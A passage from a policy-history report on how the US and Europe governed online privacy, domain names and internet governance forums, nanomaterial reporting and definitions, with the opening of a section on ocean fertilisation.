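| Busiest sites: all four practices, at least in part | no figure | no figure | 42% |

The rise from 14 to 88 per cent overstates the improvement, because the 1998 sample covered commercial sites of every size and the later ones only sites with heavy traffic. The busiest sites make a fairer comparison, and disclosure among them was already much more common in 1998. Staff also set a low bar, counting a single line such as "This is a Secure Order Form" as a disclosure. Many of the longer policies contradicted themselves, for instance by promising not to share data and then listing the partners who would receive it. Industry relied mainly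 on privacy seals for enforcement. A site could display a seal if it accepted outside monitoring, but only about 8 per cent of the random sample had one.

In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law requiring all consumer websites to follow the four practices. They wanted a statute in general, technologically neutral terms, with an agency writing the detailed rules, which resembles the adjustable regulation that Parson recommends. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to abandoning self-regulation. The *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary* accepted the need for some legislation but argued that clear notice alone would be enough in most cases.

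For a few months, Congress looked likely to pass an internet privacy law. In January 2001 the American Electronics Association, which had 3,000 member companies, urged it to act quickly. By spring the momentum had gone, according to *The Course of Internet Privacy Legislation Is Tough to Follow* (Moore, 2001). Other trade groups still preferred self-regulation, and Congress had slowed down. Then control of the Senate changed hands, and Ernest Hollings became chairman of the commerce committee. He wanted "opt-in" rules, which require a site to ask before it uses personal data. Industry had favoured an earlier "opt-out" bill, which would have let a site use the data unless the customer objected.

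### The reversal of October 2001

On 4 October 2001 Timothy Muris, whom President George W. Bush had made chairman of the FTC that summer, announced that he would not support the general privacy law his predecessor, Robert Pitofsky, had asked for. "We need more law enforcement, not more laws," Muris told a conference in Cleveland. *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* gives his reasons. A 1999 banking act had required financial firms to send their customers privacy notices, which produced a "blizzard" of mail that hardly anyone could understand. He saw no reason to regulate websites more strictly than shops, which collected more data. He also argued that the internet's growth was slowing and that nobody knew what a law would cost. He promised to raise spending on privacy by half and proposed a national list of people whom telemarketers must not call.

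Muris and the commissioners who had voted in 2000 to recommend a law used much the same survey data. Muris pointed out that the share of sites with a privacy policy had risen from 2 to 62 per cent in two years. The earlier majority had looked at what the policies offered and found that four sites in five fell short. Sheila Anthony, one of that majority, objected on the day of Muris's speech. She wrote in her *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (2001) that he had not made the case for dropping the recommendation, because the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself.

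The attacks of 11 September probably did little to change the FTC's position, although the speech came less than a month later and accounts of the period often treat the attacks as the turning point. The change of president explains the reversal better. Muris said that national security was outside the FTC's remit, his arguments had nothing to do with terrorism, and Moore had already described the loss of momentum in July. The attacks affected Congress more directly. In the week of the speech, the House judiciary committee approved the bill that became the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to collect internet records, as eWeek's *Privacy May Suffer in Wake of Attacks* (2001) reported.

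Hollings still introduced an Online Personal Privacy Act in April 2002, with some Republican co-sponsors, and his committee approved it in May by 15 votes to 8 (Datamation, *Controversial Online Privacy Bill Advances In Senate*). The computer industry association CCIA (2002) complained that the bill singled out the internet, a point Muris also made. Gaudin's (2002) *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate* reported that by September the Senate was busy with spending bills, the coming elections and homeland security, and that an aide to Hollings doubted the bill would get a vote that year. The full Senate never voted on it.

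### What happened to self-regulation, and to the law

Once the threat of a law had eased, much of the industry's self-regulation collapsed, as Peter Swire, a law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, told a Senate committee in *The Need for Privacy Protections* (2012). The Network Advertising Initiative, through which advertising companies had promised to limit their tracking of web users, had shrunk to two members by 2003. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, formed in 2000 with plans to spend $30 million to $40 million, lasted about two years. A privacy seal programme with several hundred participants stopped taking applications in 2007.

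Swire had predicted this decline in 1997, when he argued that industries regulate themselves mainly to avoid something worse. He had worked on the policy himself, and his testimony also quotes an insider who blamed part of the decline, the Network Advertising Initiative's losses, on the collapse of the online advertising market when the dot-com bubble burst. But that cannot explain why several unrelated programmes faded together, or why the Initiative revived around 2008, when the FTC became interested again. Swire also found that schemes with some government involvement lasted better. Websites kept posting privacy policies, partly because a 2003 California statute required them.

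Congress passed privacy laws for particular sectors, such as health and banking, but no general one. It came closest in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the House floor. Its supporters disagreed about whether federal law should override stronger state laws, especially California's, and how far individuals should be able to sue. A successor bill failed in 2024 when a committee canceled its vote because House leaders objected.

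By then about twenty states had passed general privacy laws, which made a national law harder to write. Many companies now wanted a national law to replace the state laws, while states with strong laws wanted to keep them. Disputes over the same two points were still holding up the children's bills in early 2026, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. The United States entered 2026 without a general federal privacy law, more than 25 years after the FTC asked for one.

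### Europe's path from directive to regulation

European governments had first regulated the use of computers in general. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, Sweden followed in 1973 and France in 1978. As these laws multiplied, the differences between them threatened to obstruct data flows within the common market, so the European Commission proposed a shared standard in 1990. The EU adopted it in October 1995 as the Data Protection Directive.

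The directive covered almost any organisation that handled personal data, whatever technology it used. Organisations needed a legal ground for using the data, people had a right to see and correct their records, and every member state had to have an independent regulator. The drafters were thinking mostly of databases. When online shops and advertising networks reached Europe a few years later, the law already covered them, so legislators who wanted to protect web users did not have to make a new case for regulating the internet.

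The directive was applied unevenly because each country turned its goals into its own law, and some regulators enforced it more actively than others. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Lobbying was intense, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. In June 2013, while the proposal was still in committee, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency collected from American internet companies. His disclosures pushed European legislators towards the regulation, and the Parliament backed it the following March by 621 votes to 10. In the United States, the September 11 attacks had had the opposite effect, drawing legislators away from a privacy bill.

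The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The GDPR is at stage 4, although critics complain that cases take years and that too many depend on Ireland, where several American companies have their European headquarters. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the regulation to reduce costs for business.

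The European directive also affected American companies, because it restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The 1997 Framework had already raised concerns about such restrictions. In 2000 the EU and the United States negotiated the Safe Harbor, under which an American company could certify that it met a set of privacy principles and then receive European data. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC could pursue a company that broke its commitments. Thousands of companies joined before the EU's highest court struck the arrangement down in 2015. The directive thus brought some American companies under enforceable privacy rules while Congress was still debating whether to pass a privacy law.

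### ICANN and the governance of internet names

Every domain name, such as example.com, depends on a master list that tells computers where to look. In the mid-1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, oversaw much of this system under US government contracts, and the company Network Solutions had a monopoly on selling .com names. This informal arrangement came under strain as names became valuable. Companies sued people who had registered their trademarks as domain names, and other firms wanted to sell names too.

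In May 1997 a group of internet engineers and international bodies signed a plan in Geneva that would have given a role to two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). The US government refused to support it. In January 1998 Postel persuaded the operators of eight of the twelve servers that carried copies of the master list to copy it from his computer instead of from Network Solutions. US officials made him reverse this within days.

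The Commerce Department published its own plan that June. In September Postel and his associates set up the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, and in November the department signed an agreement with it. The US government kept the final say over changes to the master list.

ICANN governs by contract. Companies that sell domain names must sign its terms, which require each buyer to accept a procedure for trademark disputes. A trademark owner who thinks a name was registered in bad faith can complain to a panel, and if the panel agrees, the seller must cancel or transfer the name. The 1997 Framework had suggested such a contractual scheme as an alternative to lawsuits. The procedure began operating in December 1999, and WIPO alone now handles about 6,000 cases a year. No legislature voted on this rule, but it binds people in every country and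 sellers enforce it. In practice it works like a rule at stage 4, though the usual distinction between hard and soft law does not capture this well.

ICANN's policy on trademark disputes over domain names became binding so easily partly because the owners of famous trademarks wanted it badly, and partly because domain registration has a single point of control. Anyone who registers a .com address must go through a company that has a contract with ICANN. Regulators of online privacy have never had a point of control as convenient.

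### The World Summit and the Internet Governance Forum

Many governments objected to a California company under American oversight controlling a worldwide resource. They raised the objection at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. China, Brazil and a number of developing countries wanted to move control to an intergovernmental body, while the United States wanted to keep the existing system. The Geneva meeting ended without agreement, and delegates asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a working group. Its 40 members agreed in 2005 that the world needed a forum for discussing internet policy, but could not agree on who should oversee the system and offered four different models.

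The EU, which had sided broadly with Washington, unsettled the talks in September 2005 by proposing a larger role for governments. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, wrote to the British foreign secretary urging the EU to reconsider. A compromise reached on the eve of the Tunis meeting left ICANN and the American role unchanged. Governments that wanted change got a promise of "enhanced cooperation", which the text did not define, and a new Internet Governance Forum.

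The Tunis Agenda, which set the Internet Governance Forum's mandate, gave it "no oversight function", made it non-binding and excluded it from running the internet. The forum has met every year since 2006, with governments, companies, engineers and campaigners attending on equal terms. Its supporters say it has been useful in practical ways, for example by helping to spread local exchange points that keep African internet traffic from travelling through Europe. It has never adopted a rule, and its talks stayed at stage 0 because the states that created it wanted them to.

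The other half of the Tunis bargain, enhanced cooperation, stalled. Two UN working groups tried to define it, but both ended without agreed recommendations, in 2014 and 2018. Meanwhile, the United States chose to give up its special role. On 1 October 2016 the Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN expire, and responsibility passed to ICANN's community of companies, engineers, users and governments. The transfer met part of the complaint governments had made in Tunis, but it did not create the intergovernmental body many of them had asked for.

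The UN General Assembly extended the mandate of the Internet Governance Forum in 2010 and 2015. In December 2025, at the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, it made the forum a permanent part of the United Nations, but the forum still has no power to make decisions.

### Growth and data collection

Defenders of the 1997 policy credit it with the internet's success, and Thierer has long presented it as the model for governing new technologies. Online advertising in the United States did grow quickly, from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, according to figures the FTC collected, and the country went on to produce most of the world's largest internet companies. There is some evidence that privacy rules can hold back app development. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear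 and halved the number of new ones.

Still, growth was already rapid when the Framework appeared, and public money had helped build the network. Some of the legal conditions that internet companies valued most were also set by statute, such as Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Europeans went online in large numbers under the 1995 directive, so a general privacy law did not prevent wide use. Europe produced few companies on the scale of Google or Facebook, but it also had less venture capital and a market divided by language, and the effects of these factors are hard to separate from those of the law.

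Supporters of a privacy law also made a poor forecast. In 2000 the FTC warned that online commerce would not reach its full potential without privacy protection, and cited an estimate that distrust could cost up to $18 billion in sales by 2002. People worried about their data but shopped online anyway. The economic argument for a law was therefore weaker than the commissioners thought, and the privacy argument had always been the stronger of the two.

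Critics argue that restraint let data collection become too entrenched to change. In 2000 a law would have disrupted an advertising market worth a few billion dollars. By 2024 that market was worth about $259 billion, according to its trade body, the Interactive Advertising Bureau. Collection also became harder to see. A study that Swire cited in 2012 found that 21 of the 100 most popular websites placed 100 or more cookies, small files that can track a visitor, on a user's computer. Companies other than the websites' owners placed 84 per cent of the cookies.

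Europe complicates this argument too, because it had a general privacy law throughout and much the same companies still tracked its citizens. National regulators seldom had the powers or the staff to stop them. An early American statute would probably not have prevented the advertising business from being built on personal data, but it would have given officials something to tighten later, as the directive did for the EU. Instead, each attempt in the United States has had to start with a new bill, against an industry with far more to lose than in 2000.

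## Nanotechnology, 2000–2026

In 2001 the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to promote research across its agencies. By 2004, when industry made only a few chemicals as nanoparticles on a large scale, a British expert group had listed the likely hazards and proposed specific rules. The British and US governments then asked firms to submit safety information voluntarily, but few did. The United States did not make reporting compulsory until 2017. The EU instead amended its existing laws on cosmetics, food and chemicals, and has since used one of them to ban some nanoscale ingredients.

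### The 2004 report

In June 2003 the British government commissioned a study of nanotechnology from its national academies of science and engineering. Much of the public argument then concerned "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might escape and consume the planet. Some campaigners wanted a moratorium. In *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009), the Responsible Nano Forum's collection of reflections on the study, Anthony Seaton, a physician who served on its working group, recalled that Prince Charles had endorsed the grey goo fear and that a fight like the one over genetically modified crops had seemed likely.

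The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* on 29 July 2004. The working group found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, and was more concerned about nanoscale powders.

A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide. Below about 100 nanometres, a material can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, partly because it has much more surface area for its volume. A cube one centimetre across has a surface area of 6 square centimetres, but cutting it into cubes 10 nanometres across increases the total to 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts. Solids react at their surfaces, so the tiny cubes may be far more reactive than the original. Quantum effects can also change the material's electrical, optical and magnetic properties.

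The group thought most nanotechnologies posed no new risk. It worried about free particles, which people could inhale or absorb, rather than particles fixed inside a material such as a plastic. Few researchers had tested manufactured nanoparticles, so the group compared them with better-known hazards. It compared roughly round particles with the fine particles in polluted air, and carbon nanotubes, which are rolls of carbon a few nanometres wide and up to several centimetres long, with asbestos. It concluded that some nanoparticles would be more toxic, weight for weight, than larger particles of the same chemical. But exposure was still limited to some workplaces, laboratories and a few cosmetics, and the group saw no case for a moratorium if regulators made the changes it proposed.

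The report made 21 recommendations. The tenth, which mattered most for later policy, was that regulators should treat nanoparticles of an approved substance as a new substance. Under the chemical rules of the time, a firm that began making an approved substance as nanoparticles did not have to test it again. The report also recommended that the government start a public debate before opinion became polarised, which is close to what Guston later called anticipatory governance. Few people had an opinion yet, since only 29 per cent of those surveyed in Britain had heard of nanotechnology.

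Five years later, in a collection for the Responsible Nano Forum, David Santillo, a scientist at Greenpeace, went through the recommendations one by one. Andrew Maynard, an American specialist in nanotechnology risk, also reviewed progress.

| Recommendation in 2004 | Position in 2009, according to Santillo and Maynard |
|---|---|
| Treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new substances in chemical law | EU officials, firms and campaigners still arguing over whether nanotubes differ from graphite |
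| Full safety assessment before use in consumer products | Not happening |
| Ingredient lists that name added nanoparticles | Not happening |
| No free nanoparticles in environmental clean-up until research supports it | 45 sites worldwide releasing them into soil or groundwater |
| A British research centre on the hazards, with £5–6 million a year for ten years | No dedicated centre |
| Independent reviews after two and five years | A first review in 2007 |

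Santillo works for a campaigning organisation and admitted that he did not know the current state of several issues. But Maynard, who admired the 2004 study, also found concrete progress hard to identify. Seaton was more satisfied. He thought the study had calmed both the public and researchers, and he noted that substantial research had begun even though the government provided almost no new money for it. He also doubted that a medical research funder should rank a theoretical risk from nanoparticles above pandemics or alcohol.

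### Two voluntary schemes

Regulators needed to know which materials firms were making, in what quantities and for what uses. Britain's environment department, Defra, opened a Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006. The Royal Society supported it on condition that it did not delay research on the hazards. By May 2008 Defra had received nine submissions, seven from industry and two from universities, with none in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Defra paid for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies. The scheme closed that September with 11 submissions, according to *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (Denison, 2009). Richard Denison was a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group that wanted compulsory reporting.

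The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun planning its own scheme in 2005. An advisory committee suggested a voluntary programme that November. According to Denison's *Nano Confessions*, the committee advised EPA to limit the first phase to six months and to prepare compulsory reporting rules in parallel as a backstop. EPA did not launch the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program until January 2008, more than two years later, and had no compulsory rule ready.

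The programme had two parts. In the basic part, firms had until the end of July to send EPA whatever they already knew about their materials, including properties, hazards, uses, workers' exposure and safety precautions. In the in-depth part, a few firms would pay for new tests. EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

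EPA expected 25 to 50 per cent of about 600 firms, or 150 to 300, to take part, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008). By December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had submitted something, equivalent to about 5 per cent of the 600 firms. That was about a fifth of the lowest forecast and a tenth of the highest.

| | Expected | By 8 December 2008 |
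|---|---|---|
| Firms in the basic part | 150–300 | 29, including trade associations |
| Responses in the basic part | 240 | Data on 123 materials |
| Participants in the in-depth part | 15 | 4 |

The middle row is less discouraging. The forecast of 240 comes from the launch notice, EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), which called for a separate submission on each material. If a "response" meant one material, the programme reached about half its target. Several large chemical companies took part, including BASF, DuPont and Dow, and some firms reported more than one material.

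EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) estimated that firms had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. The figure is rough because EPA staff derived it from a sales catalogue of nanomaterials and a list of consumer products advertised as nanotechnology, and the compilers of neither had checked the manufacturers' claims. Most of the submissions EPA did receive described uses and precautions, and very few included a toxicity study. EPA still called the programme a success at its halfway point, but conceded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

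The staff time required explains part of the low turnout. EPA estimated that the basic part would take about 154 hours per response and the in-depth part 2,500 hours. Many of the firms were small and had little experience with chemical regulation.

Firms also faced a legal risk. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, requires a firm to notify EPA before it makes a new chemical. Many firms were unsure whether their nanomaterial was new or a form of an existing chemical. A firm that reported in good faith might learn that it had been breaking the law, and EPA could then impose heavy penalties or stop production. Participants asked for leniency, and EPA refused. Enforcement lawyers attended the last public planning meeting, and in December 2007 EPA reportedly told a congressional subcommittee that violations were occurring. WilmerHale therefore advised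 clients to audit themselves before submitting anything. EPA did not explicitly state that it regarded carbon nanotubes as chemically distinct from graphite until 31 October 2008, three months after the reporting date.

The benefits of taking part, by contrast, went to the whole industry. If a good response had persuaded EPA not to impose compulsory reporting, firms that had sent nothing would have gained as much as the volunteers. EPA also refused to exempt volunteers from any later rule. It said it would consider the response when deciding whether to use its compulsory powers, but it had not drafted a rule that firms could fear. This case, too, fits Swire's point that industries regulate themselves mainly to avoid something worse.

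These are the reasons a lawyer could see in early 2008, and nobody appears to have systematically asked the firms that did not take part. But the reasons explain why Britain and the United States had similar results even though EPA promoted its programme much harder. Other governments concluded that reporting should be mandatory. In January 2009 California ordered several dozen companies, universities and laboratories to send data on carbon nanotubes within a year, and France proposed a compulsory register.

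### The American reporting rule

In 2007 EPA proposed, and in 2008 confirmed, that a chemical's identity under TSCA depends on its molecules, not its particle size. Titanium dioxide made as 20-nanometre particles therefore counted as the same chemical as the pigment in white paint, and a firm could sell it without prior review. This was the opposite of the tenth British recommendation. Denison (2011), in *Regulating nanomaterials to life, not death*, blamed industry pressure for the decision, although EPA's reading was also a natural one because the law defines chemicals by their molecular identity.

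Carbon nanotubes and fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, did count as new, so EPA has reviewed them before sale since 2005, restricting uses, requiring gloves and respirators, limiting releases and ordering tests. By August 2025 it had handled more than 160 notices for new nanoscale chemicals, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. The United States had a rule at stage 4 for those materials almost from the start because existing law happened to cover them.

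EPA planned three rules for nanoscale forms of existing chemicals. The first would require firms to report basic information. The second, a "significant new use rule", would require them to notify EPA before putting a nanomaterial to a new use, restoring some review before sale. The third would require them to test certain materials. In November 2010 EPA sent the first two to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews draft regulations, usually within 90 days. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, EPA had reportedly drafted the testing rule too but never sent it, because of delays at the budget office.

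Industry opposed the rules before the public had seen them. In January 2011 the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, wrote to Darrell Issa, a Republican committee chairman who had asked businesses which regulations they wanted to stop. The group complained of compliance costs and "unnecessary public alarms". At the time, a White House working group was drafting general principles for regulating nanotechnology, which it issued that June. The two draft rules stayed at the budget office for nearly four years (Denison 2014).

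The same office held up another EPA proposal, a list of "chemicals of concern", for longer than the 405 days that Denison and McCormick record for June 2011. By February 2012 the wait had reached 638 days, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *‘Chemicals of concern’ list stuck at OMB* (2012). The list covered substances other than nanomaterials, including phthalates, which manufacturers use in plastics, and several flame retardants. EPA withdrew it in September 2013 after more than three years, according to Sheppard's *EPA Quietly Withdraws Two Proposed Chemical Safety Rules* (2013). This suggests that nanotechnology's novelty was only part of the problem, since the same office also delayed rules on familiar chemicals.

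On 6 October 2014 EPA withdrew its nanotechnology drafts and resubmitted only the reporting rule, dropping the notification of new uses, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. EPA published the proposal in April 2015 and received nearly 70 comments. Industry groups disputed its cost estimate and its definition of a small business. Some commenters preferred Canada's approach, in which the government lists the substances it wants to know about so that firms need not work out whether they are covered, according to Arnold & Porter's *TSCA Rule on Nanoscale Substances* (2016). EPA published the final rule on 12 January 2017, more than eleven years after the advisory committee's paper and eight days before a change of president. The rule took effect that August.

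The rule requires firms that make, import or process a nanoscale form of an existing chemical to tell EPA what it is, how much they produce, how they make and use it, how people might be exposed, and what they know about its effects. They report once for each form. They do not have to test anything, and need only supply what they know or can reasonably find out. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) lists the main exemptions:

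- companies with annual sales below $11 million;
- small quantities for research and development;
- nanoscale films on surfaces;
- biological materials such as DNA, proteins and viruses;
- forms that a firm had already reported to EPA as new chemicals since 2005, or under the voluntary programme.

A firm planning a new nanoscale form should report to EPA 135 days before production. But EPA said the firm may start sooner if its schedule changes unexpectedly, so the waiting period does not give the agency power to stop production. In its 2015 proposal, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*, EPA estimated the cost to industry at $13.9 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year afterwards.

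The rule covers small quantities that EPA's general reporting system misses. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, that system applies only to chemicals made in amounts above 25,000 pounds, though firms must report every four years. A company that reported 50 kilograms of a nanomaterial in 2018 and now makes ten times as much would still fall far below the general threshold. Unless the company changed the material's form, EPA would have no routine way to learn of the increase.

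EPA said it collected the information to decide whether to do more. In August 2025 the agency still described its approach as the 2017 reporting rule and the review of new chemicals. The rule is at stage 3 on the scale used here, and violations can bring civil penalties. It requires firms to describe their materials but does not limit what they may make or sell.

### What counts as a nanomaterial

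Parson gave nanotechnology as one example of a name too loose to define what a rule covers. The British working group had noticed this problem in 2004 and used the plural "nanotechnologies" because the activities had only size in common.

Even size is hard to define. Regulators broadly agree that the nanoscale runs from about 1 to 100 nanometres, but most powders contain particles of many sizes. Suppose a pigment powder contains 600 round particles 50 nanometres across for every 400 that are 500 nanometres across. The powder is 60 per cent nanoscale by number but only about 0.15 per cent by weight, because a particle ten times as wide weighs a thousand times as much.

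The European Commission's recommended definition, issued in 2011 and revised in 2022, classes a powder as a nanomaterial if at least half its particles are between 1 and 100 nanometres. The American reporting rule excludes a substance if less than 1 per cent of it by weight is in that range. A pigment can therefore meet the European definition but be excluded from the American rule, because at least half its particles are in the range but make up less than 1 per cent of its weight.

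Nanoparticles tend to stick together, which causes a further problem. Suppose the pigment maker sells another powder in which 50-nanometre particles have fused into 500-nanometre clumps. Under the European definition, inspectors count the particles within each clump, so the powder is a nanomaterial. The American rule excludes it because the clumps themselves must be 100 nanometres or smaller. Denison and McCormick had urged EPA to include larger clumps because they can break apart during use or in the environment.

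| Text | Size test | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission recommendation (2011, revised 2022) | At least half the particles, by number, between 1 and 100 nanometres | None based on unusual properties |
| EU cosmetics law (2009) | 1 to 100 nanometres, with no minimum share | Insoluble or persistent in the body, and deliberately made |
| US reporting rule (2017) | 1 to 100 nanometres, at least 1 per cent by weight | Made to have properties that depend on its size |
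| US Food and Drug Administration guidance (2014) | About 1 to 100 nanometres, with attention to products up to 1,000 | Above 100 nanometres, properties or effects due to size |

A firm may therefore have to report a powder in one country but not in another. The method used to measure particle size can also change whether it must report. Some instruments estimate size from the way a suspension scatters light, which gives great weight to the largest particles, while a microscope lets staff count each particle. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which develops chemical testing methods that its members share, did not issue a guideline on measuring particle size until 2023.

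No size limit for defining a nanomaterial is clearly right. *25 years of research and regulation* (2025), a review by officials of the European Commission and the OECD and an American consultant, points out that effects that depend on size do not stop abruptly at 100 nanometres. The pharmaceutical industry often uses a limit of 1,000. A wide definition covers ordinary powders that people have used for decades, while a narrow one lets firms avoid the rule by selling a slightly coarser product. The EU is still debating the definition. In April 2024 the European Parliament blocked a revised version for food law, partly because members objected to a threshold that would leave out materials in which fewer than half the particles were nanoscale.

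Food-grade titanium dioxide, a whitener in sweets and chewing gum, is near the edge of the European definition of a nanomaterial because up to half its particles are smaller than 100 nanometres. In 2021 the EU's food safety agency concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it from food the following year under the ordinary law on food additives, which covers a substance whether or not it counts as a nanomaterial.

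### Europe's incremental approach

Soon after the British study, the European Commission adopted what it called an incremental approach, applying existing laws to nanomaterials and adapting them where necessary rather than writing a general nanotechnology law. Legislators added provisions as each law came up for revision.

Cosmetics came first, under a 2009 EU regulation that applied from July 2013. This stage 4 rule requires companies to notify the Commission six months before they sell most products containing nanomaterials, and to mark those ingredients "(nano)" on the label. Nanoscale colourants, preservatives and sunscreen filters need approval. If the Commission doubts the safety of another nanomaterial, it can ask its scientific committee for an opinion and then restrict the ingredient. In March 2024 it banned several from cosmetics, including nanoscale gold, platinum and copper.

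Engineered nanomaterials in food generally need authorisation before sale, and the ingredient list must identify them. A 2012 law on biocides, which include disinfectants and insect repellents, requires a separate assessment of nanoscale forms.

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, was the slowest to adapt. Since 2007 it has made firms register substances they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year, and provide safety data. Its original text did not mention nanomaterials. The Commission maintained that the law covered them anyway, but firms could register a substance without describing its nanoscale forms. The EU amended the annexes to REACH in 2018, and since 1 January 2020 firms have had to describe the size, shape and surface treatment of each nanoscale form or group of similar forms, and show that it is safe. This is close to the tenth recommendation of 2004, more than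 fifteen years later. Firms still do not have to register substances they make or import in smaller quantities, and Santillo had warned in 2009 that such thresholds might mean little for materials sold in very small amounts.

France created a national register of nanomaterials without waiting for REACH. Its parliament passed the legal basis in 2010, and since 2013 anyone who produces, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year has had to declare the quantity and use annually or risk a fine. In the first year, hundreds of firms declared a total of about 500,000 tonnes. The French figure includes distributors, so it is not exactly comparable with the 11 submissions in Britain and 29 participants in the United States, but mandatory reporting clearly drew more responses than voluntary reporting. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden later set up their own registers. In 2020, however,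 the French agency that runs the register reported that many declarations were too incomplete to support a risk assessment.

A 2023 review, *European nanomaterial legislation in the past 20 years*, compared EU law with 29 recommendations that the British academies and the Commission had made in and shortly after 2004. It rated 13 as met to a high degree and 14 to a medium degree. These ratings depend on the reviewers' judgement, and much work remains on the recommendations rated medium. The reviewers still wanted a uniform definition of nanomaterials, better enforcement, and changes to laws that do not account for nanomaterials, such as waste law.

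The incremental approach avoided a single vote on nanotechnology that opponents could have targeted. Legislators only had to add a clause to a law that was already in force and had officials to apply it. But cosmetics were covered years before industrial chemicals, and definitions varied from law to law.

### Whether the hazards were ordinary

By the 2010s, public debate about nanotechnology had largely stopped. Some toxicologists thought this was reasonable because the hazards had turned out to be familiar. *25 years of research and regulation* cites Donaldson and Poland (2013) and Krug (2014), who noted that researchers already knew many of the supposedly special problems from other chemicals.

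Good evidence supports this view. Intact skin proved an effective barrier, and in sunscreen studies, particles reached the blood or organs only in exceptional cases. Some metal and metal oxide nanoparticles are more toxic than larger particles of the same substance, but others are not. Much of the tonnage in the French register is materials such as carbon black and silica, which industry has used for generations. Seaton and Maynard both wrote in 2009 that nobody appeared to have been harmed by manufactured nanomaterials.

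The absence of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Laboratory instruments usually cannot distinguish manufactured nanoparticles from natural ones in soil or water, and nobody has fully checked the computer models of environmental exposure against field measurements. Lung disease from dust can take decades to appear, so if nanotubes were harming workers the way asbestos did, doctors might not have seen it yet.

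Carbon nanotubes are also the clearest exception to the reassuring view. Edinburgh researchers in a group that Seaton had helped form found that some behave like asbestos. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Seaton suggested that factories using nanotubes post the notice "Caution – asbestos-like materials in use". But even this was a familiar kind of hazard, as the working group had foreseen when it chose asbestos for comparison.

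Chemical regulation can miss a familiar kind of hazard because it usually identifies a substance by its molecules and measures it by weight. According to American government research that EPA cited in 2015, rats that inhale equal weights of insoluble particles suffer more lung inflammation, and more tumours, when the particles are smaller. A safety limit based on tests of a coarse powder could therefore be too high for a fine powder of the same substance. Toxicologists could deal with this using existing science, but regulators needed to know when a firm had switched from the coarse powder to the fine one.

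The evidence therefore supports the decision not to impose a moratorium, and probably the decision not to pass a general nanotechnology law. It does less to justify the American delay, because the rule that spent four years at the budget office was meant to find out which materials people were exposed to. The market grew during those years. The number of products containing nanomaterials increased fivefold between 2006 and 2011, according to an OECD publication that Denison and McCormick cited. By the time firms had to report, it was too late to govern many uses before they reached the market.

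Technical work continued after public interest faded, as Peters and Hogwood found with older issues. The OECD's working party on nanomaterials, set up in 2006, was still revising test methods in 2025. OECD members must accept safety data from tests that follow its guidelines, so the guidelines affect what regulators in many countries can demand. Officials have also begun to widen the subject to "advanced materials", which include more complicated combinations of nanoscale and larger components.

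In July 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the separate notification for cosmetics that contain nanomaterials, as part of a package to reduce costs for the chemical industry. The proposal would keep the requirement to label nanoscale ingredients.

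## Ocean geoengineering, 2007–2026

When companies began planning to fertilise the ocean in 2007, treaties on dumping waste at sea already existed, so governments only had to decide how to apply them rather than create a new institution. They agreed on a non-binding resolution in 2008 and adopted a binding amendment in 2013, but the amendment is still not in force.

### Ocean fertilisation

Phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift near the sea surface, take up carbon dioxide as they grow. Parts of the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific have plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but few phytoplankton, mainly because the water lacks iron. Ocean fertilisation means adding the missing nutrient to make the phytoplankton bloom. Some of the dead matter from the bloom sinks, and if it sinks deep enough, its carbon stays out of the atmosphere for centuries.

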